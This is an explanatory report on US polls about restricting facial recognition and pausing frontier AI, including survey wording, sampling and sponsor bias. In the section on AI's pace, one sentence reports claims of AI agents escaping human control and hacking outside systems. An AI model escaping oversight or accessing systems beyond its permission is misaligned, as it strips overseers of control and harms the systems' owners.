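# Public support for restricting facial recognition and for pausing frontier AI

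## What the two proposals are and how polls measure support for them

Facial recognition is software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify someone or confirm their identity. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. American polls since 2023 usually find majorities for slowing or pausing advanced AI, but no law has paused it. Some places have banned police facial recognition, although neutral polls usually find that more people accept it than oppose it.

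The poll questions may explain some of that mismatch, because "restricting facial recognition" and "pausing AI" each cover several policies, and a person can favour some of those policies and reject others.

### Facial recognition and the ways to restrict it

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the body that advises the US government on science, divides facial recognition into three steps. A detector finds the face in a picture, a feature extractor converts it into a set of numbers called a template, and a comparator gives two templates a similarity score, often between 0 and 1. Lighting, expression and the angle of the head make every photograph of a person slightly different, so whoever runs the system has to choose how high a score counts as a match. Lowering that threshold catches more true matches but also produces more false ones.

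Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one check, in which the phone compares the face in front of it with the owner's template. *Verification vs identification systems*, an explainer from the trade publication Biometric Update, contrasts this with a one-to-many search, which compares one face with a whole database to find out whose it is. The one-to-many search is harder. NIST (2019), the US standards agency, tested the two separately and let developers enter the one-to-many trials only after they had shown high accuracy at one-to-one. The political argument is mostly about one-to-many searches, but respondents may think of their phones if a survey question just says "facial recognition".

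The accuracy of facial recognition depends heavily on the photographs. The National Academies report that the best algorithms of 2023 return the right entry in 99.9 percent of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people. Mugshots are standardised portraits of cooperative people, and accuracy falls sharply without those conditions. The figure also covers only searches for people who are in the database. A camera in a shopping street mostly films people who are not, and the relevant error for them is a false match. If a system wrongly flagged one passer-by in 10,000 (an invented rate) and scanned 50,000 faces in a day, it would flag about five people by mistake.

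That street camera is an example of live facial recognition, in which the operator scans the face of everyone who walks past and compares it with a watchlist. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator starts from a recorded image of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera, and searches stored photographs for a match. The search is for one person, but the database may hold photographs of millions of people who are not suspects.

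Private businesses use facial recognition as well as the police. Shops can run the software against lists of suspected shoplifters, and landlords can use it to control who enters a building. In New York City the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, has asked for a ban on facial recognition in "public accommodations", the American legal term for businesses open to the public, such as shops and theatres. Such a ban would not restrict police use.

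The possible restrictions run from mild to severe:

- A warrant rule lets police run a search only after a judge has approved it. A serious-crime rule lets them search only when they are investigating offences above a certain gravity.
- A moratorium forbids a use until a set date, or until some condition holds, such as the passage of a law with safeguards.
- A ban on government use stops the police and other public bodies, usually with a few exceptions, and does nothing about shops or landlords.
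- A ban on private use stops businesses and does nothing about the police.

A warrant rule assumes that police will keep using facial recognition, so someone who tells a pollster that police use is acceptable can also support the rule. A poll in which most people accept police use therefore does not show that most oppose restrictions such as a warrant rule. It is evidence against majority support for a ban, at least on the use the pollster asked about.

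### What "pausing AI" has meant

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, who would use the time to agree on safety protocols that independent experts would audit. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

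The letter proposed a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explains that the institute was not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on the market, and that only a very small group of developers could train the models the pause would cover. Critics had objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It also conceded that the coordination it hoped for would take longer than six months. This is a problem for a pause that might end on a fixed date, because the safety work could still be unfinished.

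A different version ends the halt when a condition is met. The strictest condition is proof that the next systems are safe, which requires someone to decide what would count as proof. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill with a looser condition on 23 September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), the bill would stop development of the most powerful systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Proof of safety would come later, model by model, because the bill also requires federal approval before a company releases an advanced system.

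Other proposals would ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute launched a statement on 22 October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing it. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Because it has an end condition, it is a moratorium, at least in the sense used here. But the institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, as saying that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate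 safety measures. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced existing work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

These proposals would bind different people at different times. The 2023 letter would have stopped training runs that companies were planning that spring. A ban on superintelligence alone would forbid something nobody has yet built, and a company could comply while releasing a stronger model every few months, as long as none was superintelligent. Definitions of superintelligence also differ. The institute's definition requires a system that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The bill's definition, as reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, also includes any AI able to destroy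 or disempower humanity, regardless of how it performs elsewhere. The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in its documents. Survey respondents who adopt that usage could mistake a question about banning superintelligence for one about banning AI.

"AI is moving too fast" is a judgement about speed rather than one of these policies, and it leaves open who should act and how. A person can agree with it and still oppose a pause, perhaps because they expect China to continue or distrust the government that would enforce it. They may prefer audits or liability for harm, or have no remedy in mind. Polls that report "too fast" measure unease, and pollsters need a separate question to learn what people would do about it.

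### How to read the polls

A survey's quality depends first on who answers it. A probability panel recruits its members by random selection from the population. The Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* explains that most American probability panels do this by drawing random residential addresses or telephone numbers. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, and the pollster weights their answers afterwards so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting can correct for having too few young men, for example, but it cannot easily correct for differences between people who volunteer for surveys and people of the same age and sex who do not.

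Pew tested how much this matters by running six online surveys of American adults, three on probability panels and three on opt-in samples, and comparing the results with facts about the population known from other sources. The average error was about twice as large on the opt-in samples. Pew runs its own probability panel, so it has a stake in this argument. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that readers can no longer judge whether a survey is accurate by whether it recruited people at random. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of sample. The American pollsters' association took a position between these two in an older statement quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*. It said that opt-in samples have often predicted elections well, but that the evidence for them is less clear on other subjects. Support for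 an AI pause is one of those other subjects, and no election or census provides a true figure to check it against.

Random samples also have an error that pollsters can calculate. The margin of error is the range around a result within which the true figure probably lies, and for a percentage near 50 the usual formula is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents, the margin is 0.031, or about 3 points. If 52 percent of them support a ban, the true figure could plausibly be from 49 to 55 percent, so the poll does not establish that a majority supports it. The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, meaning that if the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure. The margin is larger for subgroups, and for 250 Republicans within that sample it is about 6 points.

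The margin of error accounts only for random sampling error. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point. But the question began by telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no argument against a pause. It then asked about a pause on "some kinds of AI development", which is much vaguer than a pause on training runs above GPT-4. The large sample gives a precise estimate of how people respond to that message, but adding more respondents would not show how they respond to a neutral one.

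The answer format also affects the results. In a support/oppose question, respondents give their position on a named policy. In an agree/disagree question, they respond to a statement, such as "police should be allowed to use facial recognition". This format is prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, so some people will agree with both a statement and its opposite. In a forced choice, respondents pick between two stated policies, usually with a "not sure" option. This avoids acquiescence bias, but the result depends on which alternative is offered. A pause may easily beat "no rules at all" but lose to "strict safety tests without a pause".

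Some people who have no opinion give one anyway. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the polling firm Ipsos regularly includes an invented politician in its surveys. In 2022, 6 percent of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about this person and another 6 percent "a fair amount". The review also cites a Pew finding that 4 to 7 percent of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers that lean towards the positive, which would inflate support for almost any proposal. Most opinions that people form on the spot are more honest than that. The review cites a view in political science, from John Zaller, that people answer by averaging whatever considerations come to mind. On a subject they seldom think about, most of those considerations may come from the question itself.

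A "not sure" option lets such people avoid choosing a side. Few AI surveys have offered one. In a database of questions from 2014 to 2023 that Dreksler and colleagues used, only 11 percent had a "don't know" answer. When a survey does offer the option, the share of people who chose it is worth checking before comparing the two sides. The same is true of middle answers. In a British survey that the review cites, 28 percent said AI had more risks than benefits and 14 percent said the reverse, but the largest group, 43 percent, said the risks and benefits were equal.

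Sponsors have an interest in which of these numbers the public hears. The announcement of the superintelligence statement came with a poll released by the Future of Life Institute itself. In it, 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, which is the result that bears on the proposal, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95 percent is unexplained, but it is what remains after subtracting the 5 percent who supported the status quo. If he calculated it that way, he counted everyone who was unsure, and everyone who wanted regulation but no prohibition, as an opponent of the race.

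## American polls on police and commercial facial recognition

Polls on facial recognition from campaign groups and trade associations seem to contradict each other. Some show large majorities against government tracking, and others show large majorities for police use. Surveys by pollsters with no financial or political stake in the results are a better place to start. They find that more people approve than disapprove of police use, that people trust companies much less, and that many who approve of police use also expect harm.

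### Police use in neutral polls

Smith (2019), in *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement*, reported on a Pew survey of 4,272 adults from 3 to 17 June 2019. Pew first asked how much people had heard about technology "that can identify someone based on a picture or video that includes their face". Thirteen percent had heard nothing, and Pew put the remaining questions only to the 3,722 people who had heard something. It asked them how much they trusted three groups "to use facial recognition technology responsibly". Of all adults, 56 percent trusted law enforcement agencies at least somewhat, 36 percent trusted technology companies and 18 percent trusted advertisers. Among the people who answered the question, the figures were 65, 41 and 21 percent. The published percentages are lower because the total includes people who had heard nothing, so not all of the other 44 percent distrusted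 the police.

The same survey asked whether particular uses were acceptable. Fifty-nine percent of adults accepted "law enforcement agencies assessing potential security threats in public spaces", and 15 percent did not. The rest were unsure or had never heard of the technology. The question describes something close to live facial recognition, but it gives a purpose few people would object to and doesn't specify whose faces the police would scan. Respondents may therefore have pictured very different uses, such as scanning a stadium crowd after a bomb threat or putting a camera on every street corner.

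Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports a survey of 10,260 adults conducted from 1 to 7 November 2021. A random half, 5,153 people, received the facial recognition questions, and the margin of error for a half sample was 2.3 points. Respondents first read that police could use the technology to look for possible criminals or to monitor crowds. Pew then asked whether "the widespread use of facial recognition technology by police" would be a good or bad idea for society. Forty-six percent called it a good idea, 27 percent called it a bad idea and 27 percent were not sure.

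The 59 percent of 2019 and the 46 percent of 2021 come from different questions, so the gap between them does not show a decline. Pollsters asked in 2019 whether one use was acceptable, and in 2021 whether widespread use would benefit society, which is a harder test. The 2021 question also went to everyone in the half sample, including the 20 percent who had heard nothing about police use.

The 2021 survey also asked what would happen if police use became widespread. Seventy-eight percent thought police would find more missing persons, and 74 percent thought they would solve crimes more quickly and efficiently. But 69 percent thought police would be able to track everyone's location at all times, and 66 percent thought police would monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often than others. The public was more evenly split on false arrests, as 53 percent expected more of them and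 45 percent did not.

Only 27 percent called widespread use a bad idea, so at least 26 percent of the public expected more false arrests but still called it a good idea or were unsure. Some people also approved without expecting the software to cut crime, since 46 percent thought police use was a good idea but only 33 percent expected crime to fall. Some respondents may have thought that finding missing people was reason enough to support it.

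Approval also depended on where the police would scan. Pew Research Center reported that 63 percent accepted scanning people as they enter large events such as concerts, and 61 percent at public protests. Only 31 percent accepted scanning people "as they walk down the street", and 68 percent did not. The street question is the closest of the three to everyday live facial recognition.

Seventy percent of respondents also said that a facial recognition match should not be enough evidence for an arrest if there was a small chance that the program was wrong. Sixty-four percent said police use would be more acceptable if officers were first trained in how the systems make errors, and 53 percent said the same if people were notified of the events and places where scanning took place. Fifty-one percent worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating police use, while 47 percent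 worried more that it would go too far.

### The trend since 2018

Morning Consult, a commercial polling firm, has asked a more general question over a longer period, beginning in August 2018. Its report on the first poll, *64% of Adults OK With Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Software*, found that 47 percent of 2,201 adults supported the use of the software in general and 23 percent opposed it. Among registered voters, the group the firm followed afterwards, 49 percent supported it and 22 percent opposed it.

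Ten months later, support and opposition were almost level. Morning Consult's *Voter Support for Facial Recognition Technology Slips Amid Debates Over Its Use* (2019) reported that, in a survey of 1,992 registered voters from 14 to 16 June 2019, 42 percent supported the technology and 38 percent opposed it. Opposition had risen by 16 points while support had fallen by 7, so more than half of the net increase in opposition came from people who had taken neither side. In May, San Francisco had become the first major American city to ban its police and other agencies from using the software. In June, US Customs and Border Protection disclosed that hackers had accessed images from its facial recognition programme through a subcontractor. Either event could have affected opinion, but their effects cannot be separated from those of other news using two polls ten months apart.

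Support for police use of facial recognition barely changed. In 2018, 64 percent of adults supported it, and in June 2019, 63 percent of voters approved of it. The two polls covered slightly different populations, but a large fall would still have been visible. The public argument of that year seems to have made people warier of facial recognition in general, but not much warier of police use.

Support among voters was back at 48 percent in the survey of 29 to 31 August 2025, the same level as in 2018. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) compares this with the low of 42 percent in 2019. Each survey has a margin of error of about 2 points, so sampling error would not easily produce an increase this large. The published trend covers only support, so it does not show whether opposition has fallen from 38 percent. That matters for any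 claim about public comfort, because a 48 to 22 split is very different from a 48 to 40 split.

The Pew results from September 2019 could not show a trend on their own, because Pew had no earlier results on the same questions. Route Fifty's *Study* (2019) nevertheless presented them as the latest evidence that Americans "continue to warm to the idea" of face scans by law enforcement. Three months earlier, Morning Consult had found support for the technology falling.

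Morning Consult noted in 2025 that the Trump administration uses facial recognition in immigration enforcement. No national pollster appears to have published a 2026 question on face scanning by immigration agents or in shops. The closest survey is Pew Research Center's *How Americans See Immigration Officers' Behaviors and Civilian Actions* (2026), which polled 8,512 adults from 20 to 26 January. Seventy-two percent said it was unacceptable for federal immigration officers to use people's appearance or language as a reason to check their immigration status, and 61 percent said the same of officers wearing face coverings to hide their identities.

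These answers are not a simple guide to opinion on facial recognition. A person who dislikes officers stopping people for how they look might see a face scan as a worse version of the same thing, or might prefer it, reasoning that software looks for a particular individual while an officer may be guessing from skin colour. The survey was also under way on 24 January, when border agents shot and killed a man in Minneapolis, so it recorded opinion at a tense moment.

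### Polls from campaigners and industry

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that campaigns against government use of facial recognition, released two state polls in 2019. Its Northern California branch published the *California Statewide Survey* (2019), for which David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters between 9 and 13 March. In June the ACLU of Massachusetts published a telephone poll of 503 registered voters to launch its "Press Pause on Face Surveillance" campaign.

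Two trade associations published polls the following year. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, released results from a Savanta survey of 1,018 Americans. Schoen Cooperman Research conducted the *SIA Facial Recognition Study* (2020) for the security industry through 1,000 online interviews from 5 to 7 August. The Security Industry Association summarised the study in *New Poll Shows Facial Recognition Technology Adding Value to Security and Convenience* (2020). According to Bloomberg Government's *Facial Recognition Tech Finds Public Support in Industry Survey*, the association's members include the large facial recognition companies NEC, Clearview AI and IDEMIA.

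| Poll | Who answered | Key words | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Binder Research, March 2019 | Likely California voters | Government able to "monitor and track who you are and where you go" | 82% disagree |
| David Binder Research, March 2019 | Likely California voters | Public cameras that "identify and track you" | 63% oppose |
| ACLU of Massachusetts, June 2019 | Massachusetts voters | Moratorium on government use of "face surveillance technology" | 79% support |
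| NetChoice, 2020 | Americans | Police use "to locate a kidnapped child" | 78% support |
| Schoen Cooperman Research, August 2020 | US adults | "Favorable or unfavorable view" of the technology | 59% favourable |
| Schoen Cooperman Research, August 2020 | US adults | The technology "can make society safer" | 68% agree |

The California questions are about tracking people who are not suspected of anything. The first describes the government knowing who "you" are and where "you" go, and mentions no crime, suspect or warrant. It also refers to biometric information, which can include DNA, voice or way of walking as well as the face. A voter could disagree with that statement and still want detectives to compare a robber's photograph with a mugshot database.

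The result is more reliable than the ACLU's sponsorship might suggest. Agreeing with the statement in the first question meant accepting the tracking, so acquiescence bias worked against the ACLU's position. The second question dropped the agree/disagree format and named facial recognition on public cameras, and 63 percent still opposed it. Pew Research Center, a neutral pollster, found a similar result in 2021, when 68 percent of Americans said that scanning people on the street was not acceptable, though the two surveys differ in date, place and wording.

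Americans hold similar views on automated licence plate readers, which record the plate of every passing car, whether or not the police are looking for the driver. In the National Policing Institute's *Public Opinions on ALPR Usage*, a survey of 1,435 American adults, 54.4 percent opposed police use of these readers in their community and 34.6 percent supported it. People may feel differently about scanning faces than about scanning plates, but the result suggests that many Americans do not accept surveillance simply because the police run it.

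The Massachusetts question was about a moratorium. Under the bill that the ACLU of Massachusetts supported, it would have lasted until the legislature imposed checks and balances on the technology, which the state did not yet regulate. People who like the technology but want rules for it therefore have a reason to say yes. The ACLU's term "face surveillance" also favours a yes, because the organisation uses it for software that identifies and tracks people at a distance without their knowledge or consent, which is more worrying than an investigator searching for one suspect. Ninety-one percent of the same voters thought the state needed to regulate government use, so many who did not want a moratorium still wanted rules.

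NetChoice asked about rescue. Besides the kidnapped child, its questions included a missing senior citizen with dementia (74 percent support), victims of sex trafficking (76 percent) and terrorists "during an active terrorist attack" (76 percent). Each question gives the benefit and leaves out the cost, such as which database police would search or how many other people they would scan to find the child. When the purpose was less compelling, support collapsed. Asked about government use of facial recognition to check whether people were wearing face masks, 39 percent said yes and 39 percent said no. (The published answers to that question add up to 103 percent, so at least one of the figures is wrong.)

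Schoen Cooperman Research asked Americans about facial recognition in general and found that 59 percent approved of it. Security Magazine's *Independent poll says 68% of Americans support facial recognition* (2020) gave the correct figure in its text, but its headline misreported as supporters the 68 percent who agreed that the technology "can make society safer". A person can believe that and still think the loss of privacy outweighs the added safety. The approval question followed a definition that included matching a face with an image "saved on a device", so some of the 59 percent may have been approving of face unlock on their phones.

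The study's figure for police is easier to check against other surveys. Sixty-six percent favoured police use and 22 percent opposed it, although respondents had just gone through eight statements about the technology's benefits and accuracy. A year earlier, a Morning Consult poll with no industry sponsor had found 63 percent approval, so the statements probably did not raise the police figure by much.

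### Why companies get less approval than the police

Trust in whoever runs the system explains part of the difference. Smith noted that earlier Pew surveys had found about eight in ten Americans confident that police officers would act in the public's best interests. Technology companies and advertisers did not have similar public confidence. The 2019 survey also fits this explanation, since groups with less favourable views of the police in general, such as young adults, were less willing to trust them with facial recognition.

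The questions also describe better reasons for police use than for commercial use. In the 2019 survey, the police used facial recognition to assess security threats, employers used it to track staff attendance, and advertisers used it to see how people responded to public displays. Only 30 percent of adults accepted the employers' use and 15 percent the advertisers', which offered no safety benefit. According to ETCentric's *Pew Surveys Americans' Trust in Use of Facial Recognition* (2019), Smith told Wired that Americans are "generally willing to trade off digital privacy and civil liberties" when the issue is framed as one of safety.

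Public support for companies using facial recognition is much higher when customers can see a benefit. In 2021, Pew Research Center found that 53 percent of adults favoured shops using it to confirm credit card holders at checkout, and 26 percent were opposed. That is 22 points more than the share who accepted police scanning people on the street. Schoen Cooperman Research found more support for airlines using the technology (75 percent) than for police using it (66 percent). In 2025, majorities of the voters in Morning Consult's survey approved of its use by banks, law enforcement and airport security, and on phones and tablets, but only 37 percent approved of its use by social media companies. The usual ranking of police above companies therefore partly reflects what each would use the technology for.

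Pew changed the wording of its question about apartment buildings between its two surveys. In 2019, 36 percent of adults found it acceptable for "apartment building landlords" to track who enters or leaves. In 2021, 51 percent favoured "apartment buildings" doing so. Some of the difference arises because the 2019 figure includes people who had never heard of facial recognition and did not answer. Among those who answered, 42 percent found the tracking acceptable. Growing support for private use in general does not explain the rest well, because 30 percent accepted employers tracking attendance in 2019 and 30 percent favoured it in 2021. People may react less well to a landlord watching them than to a building with a security system, but these surveys did not test that.

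Support for facial recognition in shops can depend heavily on the task. The checkout question described a one-to-one check on a paying customer, whereas a system that looks for shoplifters has to scan everyone who comes in. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that 50 percent of respondents viewed retail stores' use of facial recognition to prevent theft unfavourably. When Schoen Cooperman Research asked about use by "retail stores and businesses" without specifying a purpose, 51 percent were in favour and 30 percent opposed.

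Many people seem to disapprove of facial recognition in shops without wanting a law against it. In a poll of internet users by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, only 24 percent wanted limits that would prevent stores from using the technology against shoplifting, Biometric Update reported. That is about half the share who viewed this use unfavourably in the Brookings survey, though the comparison is rough because the two polls drew on different samples. More people support some regulation of companies. In June 2019, 58 percent of voters in Morning Consult's survey agreed that the government should regulate private companies' use of facial recognition, up from 52 percent the previous August.

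In the 2018 Morning Consult survey, 81 percent of adults were uncomfortable with an advertising company having a photo of them, 77 percent with a technology company having one, and 52 percent with the federal or state government having one. Sixty-four percent of the same respondents supported police use of facial recognition, so at least 16 percent supported it despite being uncomfortable with the government having their photo. These respondents may have assumed that the police would search only pictures of criminals.

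### How many people want a ban

None of the figures for support or approval measures opposition to a ban. A ban on police use would forbid the street scanning that 68 percent of Americans find unacceptable, but also the concert scanning that 63 percent accept and the search for a kidnapped child that 78 percent support. People asked about a ban have to weigh these uses against each other, while people asked about one use at a time do not. People could also support the technology and still favor a moratorium that ends when the rules are ready.

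The ACLU of Massachusetts found that 79 percent of the state's voters favoured a moratorium on government use of facial recognition. In a Zogby Analytics poll, three in four Massachusetts residents saw law enforcement's use as appropriate and beneficial. *New Polls Show Facial Recognition Supported By Majority of Americans* cites the Zogby poll and comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank that opposes bans. The two polls had different samples and dates, but if both percentages held for the same population, at least 54 percent of it would have to hold both views (75 + 79 − 100). Someone could consistently hold both by thinking that police should use facial recognition after the state writes the rules.

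Advocates on both sides have overlooked this distinction. Cagle (2019), an ACLU lawyer, cited the California poll in a letter urging Oakland to adopt its proposed ban. The poll's published questions concern tracking and body cameras. David Binder Research's companion summary adds one about a law requiring public debate and a vote by lawmakers before police or other agencies obtain surveillance technology. Seventy-six percent supported that law, but a city could comply with it and still vote to buy facial recognition software. In Massachusetts, the technology trade group MassTLC inferred from the ACLU's poll that support for local bans "would presumably be high". The ITIF article makes the opposite leap by citing popular uses of the technology as evidence against bans.

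Among these pollsters, only NetChoice's used the word "ban". One question asked whether the government should respond to any concerns over bias by banning facial recognition or by helping its suppliers improve it. Seventeen percent chose the ban and 83 percent chose improvement. Another question asked about responses to public concern over a new police tool "such as facial recognition". Thirteen percent preferred a ban, 65 percent new government rules, and 22 percent letting law enforcement regulate itself.

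Both questions favour the sponsor's side. The first has no "not sure" option, and its alternative to a ban is a promise to fix the problem, which is hard to turn down. The second records only first choices, so it misses people who prefer rules but would accept a ban if no rules came. Even so, 13 and 17 percent are so low that only a large distortion could hide majority support for a permanent ban.

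The same poll gives a reason to doubt that respondents rejected a ban because they thought the police needed the software. When NetChoice asked whether a ban would make law enforcement more or less capable of protecting the public, 35 percent said less capable, 33 percent said it would make no difference and 32 percent said more capable. Some of that last group may believe that bad matches waste officers' time, and others may have misread the question. Most respondents did not think a ban would weaken the police, yet few of them chose a ban.

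Two Schoen Cooperman Research questions offered a view that amounts to a ban, though they did not use the word "ban". The view was that facial recognition is invasive and "should not be used to help law enforcement". Twenty-four percent chose it in one question and 17 percent in the other, where the alternative each time was a favourable account of what the technology does for police. Together with the NetChoice results, this puts support for an outright ban between 13 and 24 percent. All of those numbers come from polls that industry groups published in 2020, and the 79 percent for a moratorium comes from a campaign for one. The neutral surveys described here asked about neither policy. A neutral pollster would have to ask the same people about both policies to find out how much of the gap is due to the sponsors and how much to the difference between a permanent ban and a temporary one.

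## American polls on slowing, pausing or banning advanced AI

Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI is moving too fast, whether companies should slow down or pause, and whether governments should forbid anyone to build a system smarter than people. Support mostly doesn't fall as the proposals get stricter. In most of these polls, around 60 to 70 percent call the pace too fast, about two-thirds favour a pause and a little over 60 percent favour a ban.

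This may be partly because pollsters usually ask about one proposal at a time, often with a condition that makes it easier to accept. When people have to choose between several degrees of caution, far fewer choose the strict ones.

### Judgements of pace

In an Economist/YouGov poll of May 2026, 71 percent of Americans said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Other polls that year found lower shares. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 percent in a survey from 17 to 23 February. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democratic campaigns, asked 6,594 people in March about "the current pace" of AI, and 57 percent said it was "moving too fast". Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported in September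 that half of voters in a new poll held that view.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled Americans from 24 to 28 September 2026. In the poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

The AP-NORC and Pew figures are almost identical only when Pew's unsure respondents are counted. Sixteen percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while the AP-NORC answers add up to 99 percent, probably because that poll had no such option. Among people who gave an opinion, 75 percent of Pew's respondents thought AI was moving too fast (63 ÷ 84), compared with 67 percent of Blue Rose's and 65 percent of AP-NORC's. People who would have said "not sure" may have settled for "about right" when they had only three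 options.

AP-NORC polled in late September, just after employees of leading AI companies had warned that the technology could kill everyone. Common Dreams said reports were "piling up" of AI agents escaping human control and hacking into outside systems. This news does not appear to have pushed opinion sharply towards "too fast", since AP-NORC's figure is only 1 point above Pew's from February and 7 points below the Economist/YouGov figure from May. The questions differ too much to rule out a modest rise.

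Many people who want AI to move more slowly are not pessimistic about it. Blue Rose Research found that 57 percent of the public thought AI was moving too fast, while 44 percent were optimistic about its future development and 41 percent were pessimistic. At least 16 percent (57 − 41) therefore thought AI was moving too fast without being pessimistic about it. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 51 percent were pessimistic about AI's effects on society, and by the same calculation this group was at least 20 percent of the public. These people may expect AI to turn out well if there is enough time to adapt to it.

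### Slowing down

In the summer of 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter regulation. Seventy-two percent wanted to slow down AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

Few people have chosen speed since then, whatever reason the pollster gave for it. The 2025 Axios Harris poll described speed as rushing development and risking mistakes, and mentioned no benefit. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 23 percent chose this option, while 77 percent wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower. The wording seems to give people little reason to choose speed, except impatience with companies that are too careful.

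A Fox News poll in December 2025 gave voters a much stronger reason to choose speed. It asked them to choose between a careful approach that would manage potential risks to the US and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement. Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down, but it won no more support for speed than an argument that offered no benefit. An AI Policy Institute poll shared with TIME in 2024 had also found that a large majority of voters were sceptical that the US should race ahead to compete with China.

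The headline on the Fox poll overstates the result. A company could be careful, by testing its models thoroughly or hiring more safety staff, and still release them quickly. Voters who favoured care also did not necessarily want laws requiring it. When Fox asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, ahead of state governments (26 percent), Congress (24 percent) and the president (11 percent). About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation at all. Since 8 in 10 favoured care, at least roughly 18 percent of voters wanted AI companies to be careful but did not want the government to oversee them.

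People also care about competition when they don't have to trade it against anything. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most of the 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed from 16 to 18 September thought the US needed to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China. Yet the preferred course was to slow down, and "very few" thought AI should stop completely. Respondents may hope that China slows down too, but the results also fit the simpler explanation that people want both safety and a lead. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China.

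Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent said the companies should slow down. The remaining 23 percent picked another option or gave no answer.

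Less than two weeks earlier, CBS News had found very few people who wanted to stop AI. Opinion probably did not change that much in between. The CBS result was about stopping AI completely, with no prospect of restarting, whereas Quinnipiac's option applied only to powerful systems and only until someone could evaluate their safety. Quinnipiac's option was therefore a conditional pause, even though the question used the word "stop".

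More people support rules that might slow AI as a side effect than support slowing or stopping it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) also found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered.

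### A temporary pause

YouGov ran the first large poll on a pause in April 2023, soon after the open letter. Sixty-nine percent supported a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", 13 percent opposed it and 18 percent did not know. The question presented only the signatories' side.

Two years later, a more moderately worded question produced nearly the same result. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a self-funded survey of 1,509 adults, conducted from 30 July to 4 August 2025. Respondents read that "some experts have proposed" a temporary pause on AI systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". Sixty-seven percent were in favour, 16 percent were opposed and 17 percent were not sure. Supporters also held their view more firmly than opponents, with 36 percent of all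 respondents strongly in favour and 5 percent strongly opposed.

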